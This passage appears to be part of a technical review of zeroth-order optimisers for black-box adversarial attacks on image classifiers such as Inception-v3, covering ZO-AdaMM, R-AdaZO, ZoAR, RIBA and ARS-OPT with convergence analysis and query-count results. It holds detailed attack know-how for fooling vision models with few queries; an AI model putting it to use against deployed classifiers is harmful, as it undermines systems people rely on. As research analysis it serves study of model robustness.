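There is no bias correction, and v̂_t is now the largest value that v_t has reached so far. The denominator therefore never falls, which prevents the steps from growing again after a run of small gradients. In the worked example v_t rises at every step, so taking the maximum would have changed nothing. Π is projection back into the allowed set, as in PGD. In the experiments, the step size α_t shrinks in proportion to 1/√t.

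The decay rates determine how closely the rule resembles a sign step. If both go to zero, the averages contain only the latest estimate ĝ_t, so m_t = ĝ_t and v_t = ĝ_t². Without the running maximum, the step becomes

ĝ_t / √(ĝ_t²) = sign(ĝ_t)

At the other extreme, Adam takes plain gradient steps if β₁ is 0, β₂ is 1 and v_t starts at 1, because the denominator then stays at 1. Chen and colleagues hoped that settings in between would combine the sign step's tolerance of noise with the plain step's accuracy.

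They tried five values for each decay rate and found that β₁ should be at least 0.9, as in ordinary Adam, but β₂ should be only 0.3 to 0.5. They argue that a small β₂ limits the damage from noise because it scales each step mainly by the current estimate. Suppose v_t has settled at 1 in some coordinate and an outlier estimate of 10 arrives. With β₁ at 0.9, the outlier adds 1 to the momentum. With β₂ at 0.999, the denominator rises only to 1.05, so the outlier moves the pixel value by 0.95 times the step size. With β₂ at 0.3, the denominator rises to 8.4, and the move is only 0.12 times the step size.

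But the running maximum then keeps the denominator at 8.4 or more for the rest of the attack. With a small β₂, each coordinate's denominator stays close to the largest estimate that coordinate has received. The rule resembles a sign step less and less as the attack continues.

### What the squared estimates measure

Adam divides by √v_t in order to give each coordinate a step size that suits its own gradients. Estimates from random directions contain very little of this information. With q Gaussian directions and a true gradient g, the average squared estimate in coordinate i is

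average of ĝᵢ² = (1 + 1/q) gᵢ² + ‖g‖² / q

The first term depends on the coordinate's own gradient, while the second is noise of the same size in every coordinate. With ten directions on Inception-v3, the noise term is about 24,000 times as large as the first term in a typical coordinate. Where the gradient is ten times its typical size, the first term is still only 0.4 per cent of the noise term. The denominators therefore differ between coordinates almost entirely by chance.

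*On Adaptivity in Zeroth-Order Optimization* (2026) makes this argument for language models. In a fine-tuning test on XSum, a collection of news articles with summaries, plain steps on estimated gradients matched Adam once the researchers tuned the step size. They conclude that scaling each coordinate separately adds computation and complexity without a meaningful benefit. The test did not involve adversarial attacks, but the argument holds whenever the number of directions is much smaller than the number of coordinates, as it is in ZO-AdaMM. It does not apply to ZOO, which estimates the gradient for each pixel value separately, so each squared estimate reflects that pixel value's own gradient.

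Momentum is one of two other parts of Adam that could still help. If the true gradient stayed the same, averaging the estimates with β₁ at 0.9 would reduce their variance by a factor of 19, as if the attacker had used 190 directions instead of ten. On Inception-v3, this would raise the typical cosine between the estimate and the true gradient from 0.006 to 0.027. The actual gain is smaller because the gradient changes as the attack alters the image.

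The other is the overall length of the step. In *Why Does Adaptive Zeroth-Order Optimization Work?*, Ye and Luo (2026) analyse a simpler rule that divides the whole estimate by one number, the standard deviation of the measured function values. They prove that this number is very likely to be nearly proportional to the length of the gradient, so the attacker can use it to adjust the step size without extra queries. In their theory, the rule converges faster than a fixed step size, even though it doesn't scale each coordinate separately.

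### When the projection cancels the step

Projection can stop a sign step or an Adam step from making any progress. Chen and colleagues give the example of minimising −2x₁ − x₂ subject to |x₁ + x₂| ≤ 1, starting from (0.5, 0.5).

The gradient is (−2, −1), so a sign step of size α moves the search from (0.5, 0.5) to (0.5 + α, 0.5 + α), which violates the constraint. The usual Euclidean projection then returns it to the nearest allowed point, which is (0.5, 0.5) again, so the search makes no progress at any step size. Yet (0.6, 0.4) is also allowed and lowers the objective from −1.5 to −1.6.

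A plain gradient step would not get stuck, because it moves twice as far in x₁ as in x₂, and the projection keeps some of this difference. The sign step removes the difference before projecting. Adam does the same when the gradients are steady, because its steps are then about the same size in every coordinate.

ZO-AdaMM avoids the problem by projecting with a weighted distance, which multiplies the squared change in each coordinate by √v̂_t. Changes to coordinates with large gradients therefore count for more. In the example, the weights are 2 and 1, and the nearest allowed point becomes (0.5 + α/3, 0.5 − α/3). With a step size of α = 0.3, this is (0.6, 0.4).

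The paper describes the constraint as an ℓ1 limit, but as written it allows an unbounded strip along which the objective can decrease without limit. A true ℓ1 limit would be |x₁| + |x₂| ≤ 1. The sign step gets stuck at (0.5, 0.5) under this constraint too, although the best point is (1, 0), so the example still supports the argument.

Whether this matters in an attack depends on the norm. An ℓ∞ limit restricts each pixel value to its own interval, so projection clips each value separately and the weights don't affect the result. A sign step can then leave a pixel value unchanged only if that value is already at its limit and the gradient points farther out, in which case the value should stay there.

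Under an ℓ2 limit, a larger change to one coordinate leaves less room for changes to the others. Suppose the clean image is (0, 0) and the allowed set is the disc centred there with (0.5, 0.5) on its edge. For the same objective, a sign step from (0.5, 0.5) moves directly away from the centre, and the projection returns it to (0.5, 0.5). The best point on the disc is about (0.63, 0.32), where the objective is −1.58 instead of −1.5. An attacker who uses Adam under an ℓ2 limit should therefore use the weighted projection, while ordinary clipping is enough under an ℓ∞ limit.

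### A weaker guarantee than for plain steps

Chen and colleagues prove that ZO-AdaMM's convergence rate is worse than the same method's with exact gradients by a factor of roughly √d, where d is the number of coordinates. For a problem without constraints, the main term in the error bound after T iterations is d/√T, compared with √d/√T for exact gradients. On Inception-v3, √d is about 518. Because the error shrinks as 1/√T, ZO-AdaMM needs about d times as many iterations to reach the same error.

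For plain steps on estimated gradients, the corresponding bound is √d/√T, which is smaller than ZO-AdaMM's by a factor of √d. Chen and colleagues point out that Adam-type methods already have this extra factor in the worst case when the gradients are exact. These bounds are upper limits on the error, so they do not show that ZO-AdaMM is slower in practice, but they give no reason to expect it to be faster.

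The theorems also don't cover the settings that worked best. The result for unconstrained problems requires β₁ to be smaller than β₂, but the experiments used β₁ = 0.9 and β₂ = 0.3. The result for constrained problems with an uneven loss surface, like a neural network's, assumes no momentum. The requirement that β₁ be smaller than β₂ may be easy to remove. The proof uses it to limit how far each update moves, but the running maximum already limits the move in any coordinate to α/√(1 − β₂), which is 1.2 times the step size α when β₂ is 0.3.

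*From Cursed to Competitive* (2026) gives a different kind of guarantee for plain steps and two forms of momentum, but not for Adam. In its analysis, the number of iterations does not depend on the number of coordinates. Instead, the search settles within a distance of the solution that depends on the number of coordinates, and suitable settings reduce that distance.

### Results on ImageNet

Chen and colleagues tested ZO-AdaMM with untargeted attacks on Inception-v3, using 100 ImageNet images and 1,000 iterations per image. Each attack began at the clean image and minimised the squared ℓ2 norm of the perturbation plus ten times a loss that reaches zero when the label changes. The perturbation had no fixed size limit, but pixel values had to stay within their valid range. Some attacks ensured this by clipping and others by a change of variable that makes invalid values impossible.

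In the table, each iteration counts as ten queries, one for each random direction. Mirror descent generalises plain projected steps by allowing other measures of distance. Perturbation sizes are squared ℓ2 lengths, averaged over successful attacks only.

| Attack | Success rate | Mean queries to first success | Squared ℓ2 at first success | Final squared ℓ2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Change of variable* | | | | |
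| Coordinate descent | 78% | 2,400 | 57.9 | 57.5 |
| Plain steps | 78% | 1,590 | 38.4 | 37.9 |
| Sign steps | 74% | 1,790 | 23.0 | 28.5 |
| ZO-AdaMM | 81% | 1,730 | 28.6 | 28.2 |
| *Clipping* | | | | |
| Sign steps (NES) | 82% | 2,290 | 82.8 | 84.4 |
| Plain steps | 78% | 1,120 | 60.3 | 58.1 |
| Mirror descent | 76% | 1,980 | 35.1 | 35.1 |
| ZO-AdaMM | 78% | 1,970 | 23.8 | 23.7 |

ZO-AdaMM had the smallest final perturbation in both groups, though with the change of variable it was almost the same as for sign steps. Plain steps reached their first success sooner in both groups, and with clipping ZO-AdaMM took 76 per cent more queries to get there. The paper nevertheless describes ZO-AdaMM as the fastest to converge, based on how quickly the attack loss fell. With only 100 images, a difference of a few points in success rate could easily be chance, so the success rates don't show which method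 is better.

The sign step is a more likely cause of NES's poor final results than the projection problem, which Chen and colleagues suggest as a possible explanation. The projection problem cannot be the cause here, because the only constraint was the pixel range, which is a box. The sign step changes every pixel value by the full step size, however weak the evidence for that change. At a step size of 0.01, the largest Chen and colleagues tried, a single sign step has a squared ℓ2 length of 27.

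ZO-AdaMM used 10,000 queries per image, compared with up to 384,000 for ZOO. However, its perturbations were larger, with an ℓ2 norm of about 5 compared with ZOO's mean of 1.20, and it succeeded somewhat less often. The two papers used different images, so this comparison is approximate.

In another test, the attacker had to find one universal perturbation to fool the model on as many of 100 images as possible. After 40,000 iterations, ZO-AdaMM had the highest success rate and the smallest perturbation. It fooled the model on 84 per cent of the images with a squared ℓ2 norm of 38.4. Mirror descent, the closest rival, reached 79 per cent with 47.4, which makes ZO-AdaMM's perturbation 10 per cent smaller in ℓ2 norm.

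None of the rival methods used momentum, so these tests cannot show whether ZO-AdaMM gained from momentum or from dividing by the squared average. Momentum alone can help. When Du and colleagues added it to their attack, which starts from a grey image, the mean number of queries fell by 13 per cent. Step size also matters. In a smaller universal test on ten images, plain projected steps ended with a total loss of 1,072 at a step size of 0.01 and 147 at 0.001. Chen and colleagues tuned the step size for every rival, but they chose the value that gave the best final result, which may not be the one that leads to success soonest.

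ZO-AdaMM has since become a baseline for other adaptive methods, including R-AdaZO, which *Refining Adaptive Zeroth-Order Optimization at Ease* (2025) introduced.

### First success and final distortion

In their 2020 primer, Liu and colleagues compared four of these methods on a few ImageNet images, again with untargeted attacks on Inception-v3. The text mentions five images, but the results cover six. Each table cell shows the number of queries before the first success, then the ℓ2 norm of the perturbation.

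| Image | Plain projected steps | Mirror descent | Sign steps (NES) | ZO-AdaMM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brambling | 7,640; 35.2 | 29,980; 9.0 | 22,110; 55.0 | 53,300; 8.1 |
| Cannon | 150; 87.7 | 350; 26.0 | 1,080; 34.6 | 1,710; 5.7 |
| Pug | 130; 72.3 | 260; 21.0 | 830; 28.7 | 790; 4.6 |
| Fly | 50; 111.1 | 140; 30.1 | 430; 28.9 | 540; 4.4 |
| Armadillo | 210; 172.7 | 570; 45.1 | 2,280; 40.1 | 2,780; 6.3 |
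| Balloon | 5,830; 35.9 | 15,830; 10.9 | 15,340; 51.7 | 32,900; 7.7 |

On every image, plain steps succeeded first and ZO-AdaMM had the smallest perturbation. ZO-AdaMM needed about 6 to 13 times as many queries as plain steps, but its perturbations were 4 to 27 times smaller. With a budget of 10,000 queries, plain steps would have succeeded on all six images and each of the other methods on four.

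But many of the quick successes would not count as adversarial examples in the usual sense. The perturbation of 172.7 on the armadillo image changes a typical pixel value by a third of the full brightness range, which anyone would notice. ZO-AdaMM's perturbation of 6.3 on the same image changes it by about 3/255 of that range. In their tests of pasted patches on Inception-v3, Brunner and colleagues accepted only perturbations with an ℓ2 length below 25.89. ZO-AdaMM would meet that limit on all six images, mirror descent on three, and plain steps and NES on none.

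The ranking therefore depends on whether the attacker wants any misclassification or one with a small perturbation. A fair comparison would count the queries each rule needs to get below the same perturbation size. The primer gives only one pair of numbers per attack, so it does not show how quickly plain steps could have reduced their large perturbations after the label changed.

The step size may also account for part of the trade-off. Mirror descent's perturbations were 3.3 to 3.9 times smaller than those of plain projected steps on every image, but it needed 2 to 4 times as many queries. With ordinary Euclidean distance, the two methods are the same rule, so if the tests used that version, a smaller step size is the most likely explanation for such a regular difference. Plain steps could then produce smaller perturbations without Adam by using more queries, though these six images do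 not show whether the perturbations could be as small as ZO-AdaMM's.

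## Adaptive optimisers that reduce noise or reuse queries

ZO-AdaMM smooths its gradient estimates to choose a direction, but squares the raw estimates to set the length of each step. Nearly all of a raw estimate is noise, and positive and negative errors no longer cancel once they are squared. The noise therefore inflates the denominator of the update and shortens every step, even where the smoothed gradient is right. R-AdaZO smooths the estimates before squaring them, and ZoAR reuses old queries to make each estimate less noisy. RIBA avoids noisy estimates by training a small model on the target's outputs and following that model's exact gradients.

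### Smoothing before squaring

*Refining Adaptive Zeroth-Order Optimization at Ease* introduces R-AdaZO, which differs from ZO-AdaMM in one line. In the table, g_t is the latest gradient estimate and α is the step size. Both columns omit the small constant that prevents division by zero, and this version of ZO-AdaMM has no running maximum.

| | ZO-AdaMM | R-AdaZO |
|---|---|---|
| Smoothed gradient | m_t = β₁ m_{t−1} + (1 − β₁) g_t | the same |
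| Average of squares | v_t = β₂ v_{t−1} + (1 − β₂) g_t² | v_t = β₂ v_{t−1} + (1 − β₂) m_t² |
| Update | x_t = x_{t−1} − α m_t / √v_t | the same |

When β₁ is 0.9, smoothing divides the noise variance by 19. If the estimates are almost pure noise, ZO-AdaMM's numerator is about √19, or 4.4, times smaller than its denominator, so a typical step is only 0.23α. In R-AdaZO, the numerator and denominator are equally smooth, so a typical step is about α.

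The earlier worked example, with both decay rates at 0.5, shows a side effect:

| Rule | Estimates 4, −3, 4 | Total | Estimates 1, 1, 1 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | 0.707, −0.171, 0.500 | 1.04 | 0.707, 0.866, 0.935 | 2.51 |
| R-AdaZO | 1.414, −0.471, 1.209 | 2.15 | 1.414, 1.279, 1.175 | 3.87 |

R-AdaZO moves farther than Adam in both coordinates, with a total 2.1 times Adam's where the estimates disagree and 1.5 times where they agree. It slows down less than Adam when estimates keep changing sign, because its denominator shrinks along with m_t.

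### The test on one MNIST image

In attacks on a single MNIST digit with an ℓ∞ limit of 0.2, R-AdaZO needed a mean of 2,900 iterations over five repeats. ZO-AdaMM needed 15,500, and ZO-RMSProp, which divides in the same way as ZO-AdaMM but has no momentum, needed 15,600. Each iteration took three queries, one at the current image and one at a nearby point in each of two random directions. The totals were therefore about 8,700 queries for R-AdaZO, 46,500 for ZO-AdaMM and 46,800 for ZO-RMSProp.

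The paper attributes the 5.4-fold speed-up to a second average that better reflects the shape of the loss. But an MNIST image has 784 pixel values, and with two directions per estimate, noise makes up about 99.7 per cent of ZO-AdaMM's average of squares in a typical coordinate. Smoothing the estimates before squaring them lowers this share only to about 95 per cent. The denominators therefore still reflect little of each pixel value's own gradient, and the smoothing mainly makes every step about 4.3 times longer.

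A larger step size would do much the same for ZO-AdaMM. All three methods used a step size of 0.01, so the test cannot show whether one method had a better update rule or the step size was too small for the other two. The near tie between ZO-AdaMM and ZO-RMSProp fits the step-size explanation, because momentum spreads each estimate over several steps but leaves the total distance moved unchanged as long as the denominator hardly changes. The researchers also set β₂ to 0.99 for every method, although Chen and colleagues had found that ZO-AdaMM worked best with values of 0.3 to 0.5.

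The paper compares upper bounds on the average size of the gradient during the search. At β₁ = 0.9, the part of the bound that depends on noise is up to 2.1 times smaller for R-AdaZO. The proof also shows that a higher β₁ smooths out more noise but gives more weight to estimates from earlier points in the search. In a test on a simple quadratic function, the smoothed gradient was closer to the true direction than the raw estimate, but its accuracy fell slightly at very high values of β₁.

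### Gradient estimation as policy optimisation

*Zeroth-Order Optimization is Secretly Single-Step Policy Optimization* (Qiu, Xie and colleagues, 2025) uses a noise-reduction method from reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trying actions and receiving rewards. The program's rule for choosing actions is called a policy, and policy optimisation adjusts that rule to raise the expected reward.

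In an attack, the current image x is the centre of a cloud of random images x + μu, where u is a Gaussian direction and μ sets the size of the cloud. Drawing one of these images is the action, and the reward is the negative of its loss L. Each attempt ends after one action. REINFORCE, a standard method of policy optimisation, then gives this gradient estimate for each draw:

estimate = [L(x + μu) − b] / μ × u

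The number b is called the baseline. Setting b to L(x) gives the finite-difference estimate that score-based attacks use. Because u averages to zero, any b that does not depend on u gives the same average estimate, so the attacker can choose the b that gives the least noise.

Qiu and colleagues prove that, for directions of equal length, the best constant to subtract is the average loss over the cloud. Suppose that L(x) is 1.00 and four nearby images have losses of 1.07, 1.13, 1.09 and 1.11. All four directions make the loss worse by about 0.10. This shared rise comes from the curvature of the loss and does not help to identify the better directions, but the estimate multiplies it by a random direction each time, which adds noise. Subtracting the average of 1.10 instead of L(x) leaves −0.03, 0.03, −0.01 and 0.01, which show how the directions compare.

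### Reusing old queries

Their attack method, ZoAR, combines this averaged baseline with a store of recent queries. In the attack test, each iteration made two new queries, and the store kept those from the last six iterations. Each estimate therefore used 12 losses, and the baseline was their average.

The ten older losses come from earlier images, so on average the estimate equals the mean gradient over the last six points instead of the gradient at the current one. Keeping losses from more iterations reduces the noise but increases this error, which also grows with the step size.

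ZoAR changes only the estimate, so it works with either update rule. Qiu and colleagues tested it with both rules on a small convolutional network trained on MNIST. The table shows how many iterations the attack took to succeed, averaged over five runs.

| Gradient estimate | ZO-AdaMM's update | R-AdaZO's update |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 6,530 | 2,330 |
| Average of the last six ordinary estimates | 3,690 | 2,330 |
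| Averaged baseline, no old queries | 3,260 | 1,240 |
| ZoAR (averaged baseline and old queries) | 1,100 | 856 |

With ZO-AdaMM's update, ZoAR was 5.92 times as fast as the ordinary estimate, but with R-AdaZO's it was only 2.72 times as fast. The researchers think the gain is smaller with R-AdaZO because it has already removed some of the noise. The second row supports this explanation. Averaging six independent estimates cuts their variance by 83 per cent, which shrinks ZO-AdaMM's denominator and lengthens its steps. R-AdaZO's denominator uses estimates that momentum has already smoothed, and averaging six consecutive ones cuts the variance by only about 18 per cent. In the test, this averaging did not speed up R-AdaZO at all.

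R-AdaZO's advantage over ZO-AdaMM also shrinks. It was 2.8 times as fast with ordinary estimates, which is about half its lead in the earlier paper, and 1.3 times as fast with ZoAR. The gap with ZoAR is about 240 iterations, similar to the standard deviations of 280 and 220, so five runs are too few to confirm it.

ZoAR also saves a query per iteration, because its baseline does not require the loss at the current image, but the attacker still has to check whether that image fools the model. With a check at every iteration, ZoAR cuts ZO-AdaMM's total from about 19,600 queries to 3,300, and R-AdaZO's from 7,000 to 2,600. Checking only every tenth iteration would reduce ZO-AdaMM's total further, to about 2,300.

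The large random changes in this test probably helped ZoAR. Every method used a μ of 0.5, a hundred times the value in the R-AdaZO paper. Qiu and colleagues note that ordinary estimates commonly use 0.001 and that ZoAR works well with larger values. The averaged baseline removes a common rise that grows with μ, so the baseline may help much less when μ is small.

A follow-up method, ZoVH, also uses stored queries to estimate the curvature of the loss, and adjusts each step accordingly. *Revisiting Zeroth-Order Hessian Approximation* (Qiu, Hong and colleagues, 2026) compares these methods in an MNIST attack. Averaged over ten runs, the ordinary method took 1,629 iterations, ZoAR took 538 and ZoVH took 403. Without old queries, ZoVH took 536, but it still used the averaged baseline, so this figure does not isolate the effect of curvature. HiZOO, an earlier curvature-based method without that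 baseline, took 1,045.

### Beyond MNIST

The attack tests of R-AdaZO, ZoAR and ZoVH all used MNIST, and none included a comparison with a strong score-based attack such as Square Attack. They show that one estimate or update rule beats another inside the same simple attack, but not that the resulting attack is efficient.

R-AdaZO has also worked on much larger problems outside adversarial attacks. When its developers fine-tuned language models with 1.3 billion and 13 billion parameters, it reached the same training loss 4.29 and 3.75 times as fast as competing methods. These speedups are close to the 4.4-fold difference in step length that pure noise would produce, and the methods again used the same step-size setting.

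On ImageNet, the refined average would contain even less information about individual pixel values. With ten directions per estimate on Inception-v3, about 99.9 per cent of the average would be noise in a typical coordinate. Reusing old estimates would also add little to momentum. Even if the gradient stayed constant, averaging over six iterations as well as using momentum would raise the typical cosine with the true gradient only from 0.027 to about 0.029. The averaged baseline could still help if μ is large.

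Other methods that smooth the loss with random noise have been tested on ImageNet. *Power Homotopy for Zeroth-Order Non-Convex Optimizations* (2025) reports that its method, GS-PowerHP, succeeded on 78 per cent of 100 images, compared with 47 per cent for the related GS-PowerOpt, with perturbations of similar size. A better search can therefore matter at ImageNet's scale, but this result is not evidence for R-AdaZO or ZoAR.

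### Training a local model between queries

*Reinforcement Learning Inspired Black-box Adversarial Attacks for Computer Vision* (Krone, Hoemann and Hallerbach, 2026) proposes RIBA, a score-based, untargeted attack with an ℓ∞ limit. RIBA also treats each perturbation as an action, but uses the answers differently. It adapts soft actor-critic, a reinforcement-learning method, so that the actor proposes perturbations and the critic predicts how well they will work.

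For a CIFAR-10 image, the actor is simply a mean and a standard deviation for each of the 3,072 pixel values. The critic is a network with one hidden layer of six units, or about 18,000 parameters. Both start untrained for every image. After trying five random perturbations, the attacker repeats these steps:

1. Draw a perturbation from the actor, squeeze it into the size limit and send the altered image to the target. This takes one query.
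2. Stop if the label is wrong. Otherwise, compute the reward, which is the logarithm of the highest confidence in any wrong class minus the logarithm of the confidence in the correct class.
3. Store the perturbation with its reward, and update the critic 40 times on batches of stored pairs so that it predicts the rewards better.
4. Update the actor 120 times so that it proposes perturbations with higher predicted rewards. An extra term in the actor's objective keeps the proposals varied.

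The updates use AdamW, a version of Adam that also pulls parameters slightly towards zero. The attacker can compute the critic's gradients exactly and without queries, so the optimiser does not need noisy finite differences. The critic is in effect a surrogate model trained only on the target's outputs for perturbed versions of one image. Its gradients are exact for the critic but may be wrong for the target, especially early on, when the critic has been trained on only a few perturbations.

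Stored answers also stay useful for longer than in ZoAR, because each one pairs a particular perturbation with its reward, which doesn't change as the search moves.

### Results against Square Attack

Krone and colleagues allowed 10,000 queries per image. They attacked 9,498 CIFAR-10 images with a perturbation limit of 8/255, and 1,000 ImageNet images per model with a limit of 0.05. Each cell shows the success rate, then the mean and median number of queries for successful attacks.

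| Target | SimBA | Square Attack | RIBA |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 99.8%; 233; 116 | 100%; 147; 67 | 100%; 107; 50 |
| Inception-v3, ImageNet | 84.8%; 1,567; 1,021 | 99.6%; 221; 31 | 99.2%; 239; 66 |
| ViT-B/16, ImageNet | 80.4%; 1,154; 690 | 99.9%; 204; 102 | 100%; 311; 79 |

RIBA clearly did best on CIFAR-10, where its mean query count was 27 per cent below Square Attack's. However, the researchers also tuned RIBA's settings on CIFAR-10, while Square Attack ran with its recommended settings.

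On Inception-v3, Square Attack had a lower mean query count than RIBA and less than half its median. Counting each failure as 10,000 queries would put the means further apart, at about 260 for Square Attack and 317 for RIBA. On ViT-B/16, a vision transformer, RIBA's median was 23 per cent lower than Square Attack's but its mean was 52 per cent higher, so RIBA must have needed a very large number of queries for a minority of images.

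Krone and colleagues attribute Square Attack's early successes on Inception-v3 to its starting point of vertical stripes, which suit convolutional networks. If they are right, an attacker could try replacing some of RIBA's five random starting perturbations with striped ones, but the published tests do not include this combination. RIBA did better on the hardest 5 per cent of images for each attack on Inception-v3, needing a mean of 2,069 queries compared with Square Attack's 2,779. Its high mean on the transformer suggests that this advantage does not extend to every model.

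On ImageNet, RIBA's actor still produces a 32 × 32 perturbation, which the attacker enlarges to the size of the image. For Inception-v3, the attacker first repeats the perturbation to fill a 64 × 64 square, because this worked better in the researchers' trials. The attack therefore still searches only 3,072 values, not every pixel value in the image, and some of RIBA's efficiency on ImageNet must come from this restriction.

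They also attacked 100 CIFAR-10 images on a large adversarially trained network. RIBA succeeded on 18 per cent, the same rate as white-box PGD with up to 10,000 steps, and needed a median of 414 queries. This comparison did not include Square Attack.

### What the local updates buy

RIBA makes 160 local updates for almost every query. At the mean query counts, that is about 17,000 updates per image on CIFAR-10 and 38,000 on Inception-v3. Square Attack needs almost no local computation.

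Most of these updates save few queries. In a test on 200 CIFAR-10 images, RIBA needed a mean of 120 queries with 20 actor updates per query, 115 with 60, 107 with 120 and 108 with 160. Other choices mattered far more. Removing the logarithms from the reward raised the mean from 107 to 579, and using the standard setting for how varied the proposals should be raised it to 306.

Krone and colleagues give no running times. The critic is small, so each update should be quick, but the updates have to run one after another. If each took a millisecond, an average CIFAR-10 attack would need 17 seconds of computing to use 40 fewer queries than Square Attack. At the price Ilyas and colleagues quoted in 2018, 40 queries cost about 10 cents. The extra computing therefore makes most sense when the target limits queries or checks for bursts of similar images.

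An attacker who is short of time can also draw several perturbations from the actor and send them together. On CIFAR-10, the mean number of batches was 24 with eight perturbations per batch and 13 with 64. Batching reduces the rounds of waiting and training, but it uses up to 192 and 832 queries respectively, instead of 107, which cancels the reduction in queries from the local updates. The paper presents batching as a special advantage of RIBA, although an attacker using NES can also send all the queries for one gradient estimate at once.

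## Momentum when only the label is visible

R-AdaZO, ZoAR and RIBA all need the model's confidence scores. A hard-label attacker learns much less from each query, so every gradient estimate takes more queries, and a wasted estimate loses more of them. Xu and colleagues' hard-label attack, ARS-OPT, uses momentum to determine both where to estimate the gradient and how to move afterwards.

### Two hundred queries for one step

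In Sign-OPT, the attacker spends 200 queries on sign tests to estimate the gradient of the boundary distance g(θ), takes one plain descent step, and then discards the estimate. A budget of 10,000 queries therefore allows fewer than 50 updates. The estimates are also poor. On a 299 × 299 pixel image, 200 tests give a typical cosine of only 0.022 with the true gradient. Momentum averages old estimates into later steps, which takes no extra queries.

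It is hard to get a better estimate out of the same 200 tests. In the Sign-OPT paper, Cheng and colleagues also tried SVM-OPT, a variant that finds the shortest vector agreeing with every test instead of adding up the signed directions. The two methods performed about equally well, probably because random directions are nearly perpendicular in thousands of dimensions, so both calculations give almost the same vector. Cheng and colleagues also found that changing the number of tests per estimate affected how quickly the attack converged but not how small the perturbation finally became.

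Cheng and colleagues wrote in the earlier OPT paper that any zeroth-order optimiser could minimise g(θ). They chose plain steps along random directions, which worked better than changing one coordinate at a time. They set the size of each step with a line search, which takes extra queries but makes the attack more stable and avoids tuning the step size by hand.

### Estimating the gradient further ahead

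ARS-OPT adapts accelerated random search, a method that Nesterov and Spokoiny published in 2017 and that other researchers had already used in score-based attacks. The attacker keeps two directions. One is the current search direction θ, which gives the adversarial example. The other is a momentum direction m, which accumulates past gradient estimates. Both start out the same, and each update has three steps:

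1. Mix the two directions to get a look-ahead direction, θ̃ = (1 − α)θ + αm, where α is between 0 and 1.
2. Estimate the gradient of g at θ̃. The attacker runs sign tests there, adds up the signed directions and scales the sum to length 1, which gives a vector v. The attacker then measures how steeply g rises along v, using binary searches. This slope leads to two estimates, a biased one, p, and an unbiased one, ĝ.
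3. Update both directions: θ becomes θ̃ − p/L̂, and m becomes m − (ζ/α)ĝ.

L̂ is an upper limit on how quickly the gradient of g can change, so 1/L̂ acts as a fixed step size. ζ comes from the convergence analysis and depends on how accurate the estimates are. The attacker recalculates α at every update.

This example of an update uses two pixel values and one test direction. If θ is (1, 0), m is (1, 0.4) and α is 0.5, the look-ahead direction is (1, 0.2). The sign test gives v = (0.6, 0.8), and g rises along v with a slope of 0.5. The biased estimate is the slope times v, or (0.3, 0.4), and in this example the unbiased estimate is twice as long, (0.6, 0.8). If L̂ is 2, subtracting half the biased estimate from the look-ahead direction gives a new θ of (0.85, 0). If ζ/α is 0.25, subtracting a quarter of the unbiased estimate from m gives a new m of (0.85, 0.2). The next look-ahead direction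 will lie between the new θ and the new m.

A plain descent step uses the slope at the current direction, even if the slope is about to change. An estimate at the look-ahead direction reflects some of that change, so Xu and colleagues describe the update as using the curvature of g without measuring it.

### Why there are two estimates

The biased estimate p is the part of the true gradient that lies along v. It is too short, because v points only slightly towards the gradient. Averaged over all the random directions the attacker might have drawn, p equals the true gradient divided by

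k = d / [(2/π)(q − 1) + 1]

where d is the number of pixel values and q is the number of sign tests. Multiplying p by k therefore gives an estimate that is right on average, ĝ = kp. With 200 tests, k is 24 on CIFAR-10, 1,179 on an ImageNet image of 224 × 224 pixels and 2,100 on one of 299 × 299.

The search direction has to use the short estimate. On the smaller ImageNet image, ĝ is typically 34 times as long as the true gradient, and nearly all of it points the wrong way, so a step of 1/L̂ along ĝ would greatly overshoot. The same step along p cannot increase g if L̂ is a true upper limit and the measured slope is accurate.

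The momentum direction needs the long estimate because the convergence proof sums many momentum updates, and their errors cancel on average only if each estimate is unbiased.

In ARS-OPT, however, both estimates point in the same direction, so the attacker could use p for both updates and multiply the momentum step by k instead. Using separate estimates matters once the attacker adds surrogate gradients, because the two estimates then point in different directions.

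### Adding surrogate gradients

PARS-OPT adds one or more surrogate models to ARS-OPT. The attacker computes the surrogate gradients and forms the biased estimate as in Prior-OPT, the attack by Ma and colleagues, but measures the slopes at the look-ahead direction.

For the unbiased estimate, the attacker scales up only the part that comes from random directions. With s surrogates, the factor is

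(d − s) / [(2/π)(q − s − 1) + 1]

The surrogate parts need no scaling, because the attacker has measured the gradient's component in each of those directions. The random part stands in for all the remaining dimensions, but the tests cover only a small fraction of them.

A good surrogate also lets the attacker use more momentum. If its gradient has a cosine similarity of 0.1 with the true gradient, ζ is about 13 times as large on an ImageNet image of 224 × 224 pixels. According to the theory, the attack then needs about 3.6 times fewer updates. But the attacker has to estimate how good the surrogate is before choosing the look-ahead direction, and this estimate takes further binary searches at the current direction.

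### What the convergence rates assume

Xu and colleagues prove that an idealised version of the attack converges at a rate of order 1/T², where T is the number of updates. They give a rate of order (ln T)/T for a variant of Sign-OPT. If T grows from 100 to 1,000, the first bound falls by a factor of 100 and the second by about 6.7.

Both the proof and the comparison assume that g is smooth and convex. Convexity means that g at the midpoint of two directions is never larger than the average of its two values. The boundary distance cannot satisfy this unless it is the same in every direction. For example, if g is 2 in direction a and 10 in direction b, convexity limits it to at most 6 at their midpoint. Shrinking a to a thousandth of its length leaves its boundary distance at 2, so the limit at the new midpoint is still 6. But the new midpoint points almost exactly along b, where g is about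 10. Something like convexity might hold near a good direction if all directions had the same length, but the theorem does not require equal lengths.

The idealised algorithm also uses the true values of quantities that a real attacker has to estimate, such as how well each surrogate matches the target. The practical version also caps the length of the biased estimate.

Even if the assumptions held, the faster rate would come too late for a typical attack. For ARS-OPT, the bound on the remaining error has the form

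constant / (1 + cT/k)²

where c depends on the settings and is ½ for a natural choice. With k at 1,179, the bound falls by only 4 per cent over 50 updates. Plain steps along p have a bound of order k/T under the same assumptions, compared with k²/T² for the accelerated method. The accelerated bound becomes the smaller one only after about k updates. At 200 queries each, that is roughly 236,000 queries on an ImageNet image of 224 × 224 pixels, but only about 4,800 on CIFAR-10. These are upper limits on the error, so momentum may still help sooner in practice, but the theory gives no reason to expect it.

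Cheng and colleagues' original guarantee for Sign-OPT does not assume convexity. It bounds the average length of the gradient by a term of order √d/√T plus one of order d/√q. The guarantee is weak because the second term does not shrink as the attacker makes more updates.

### ARS-OPT against Sign-OPT

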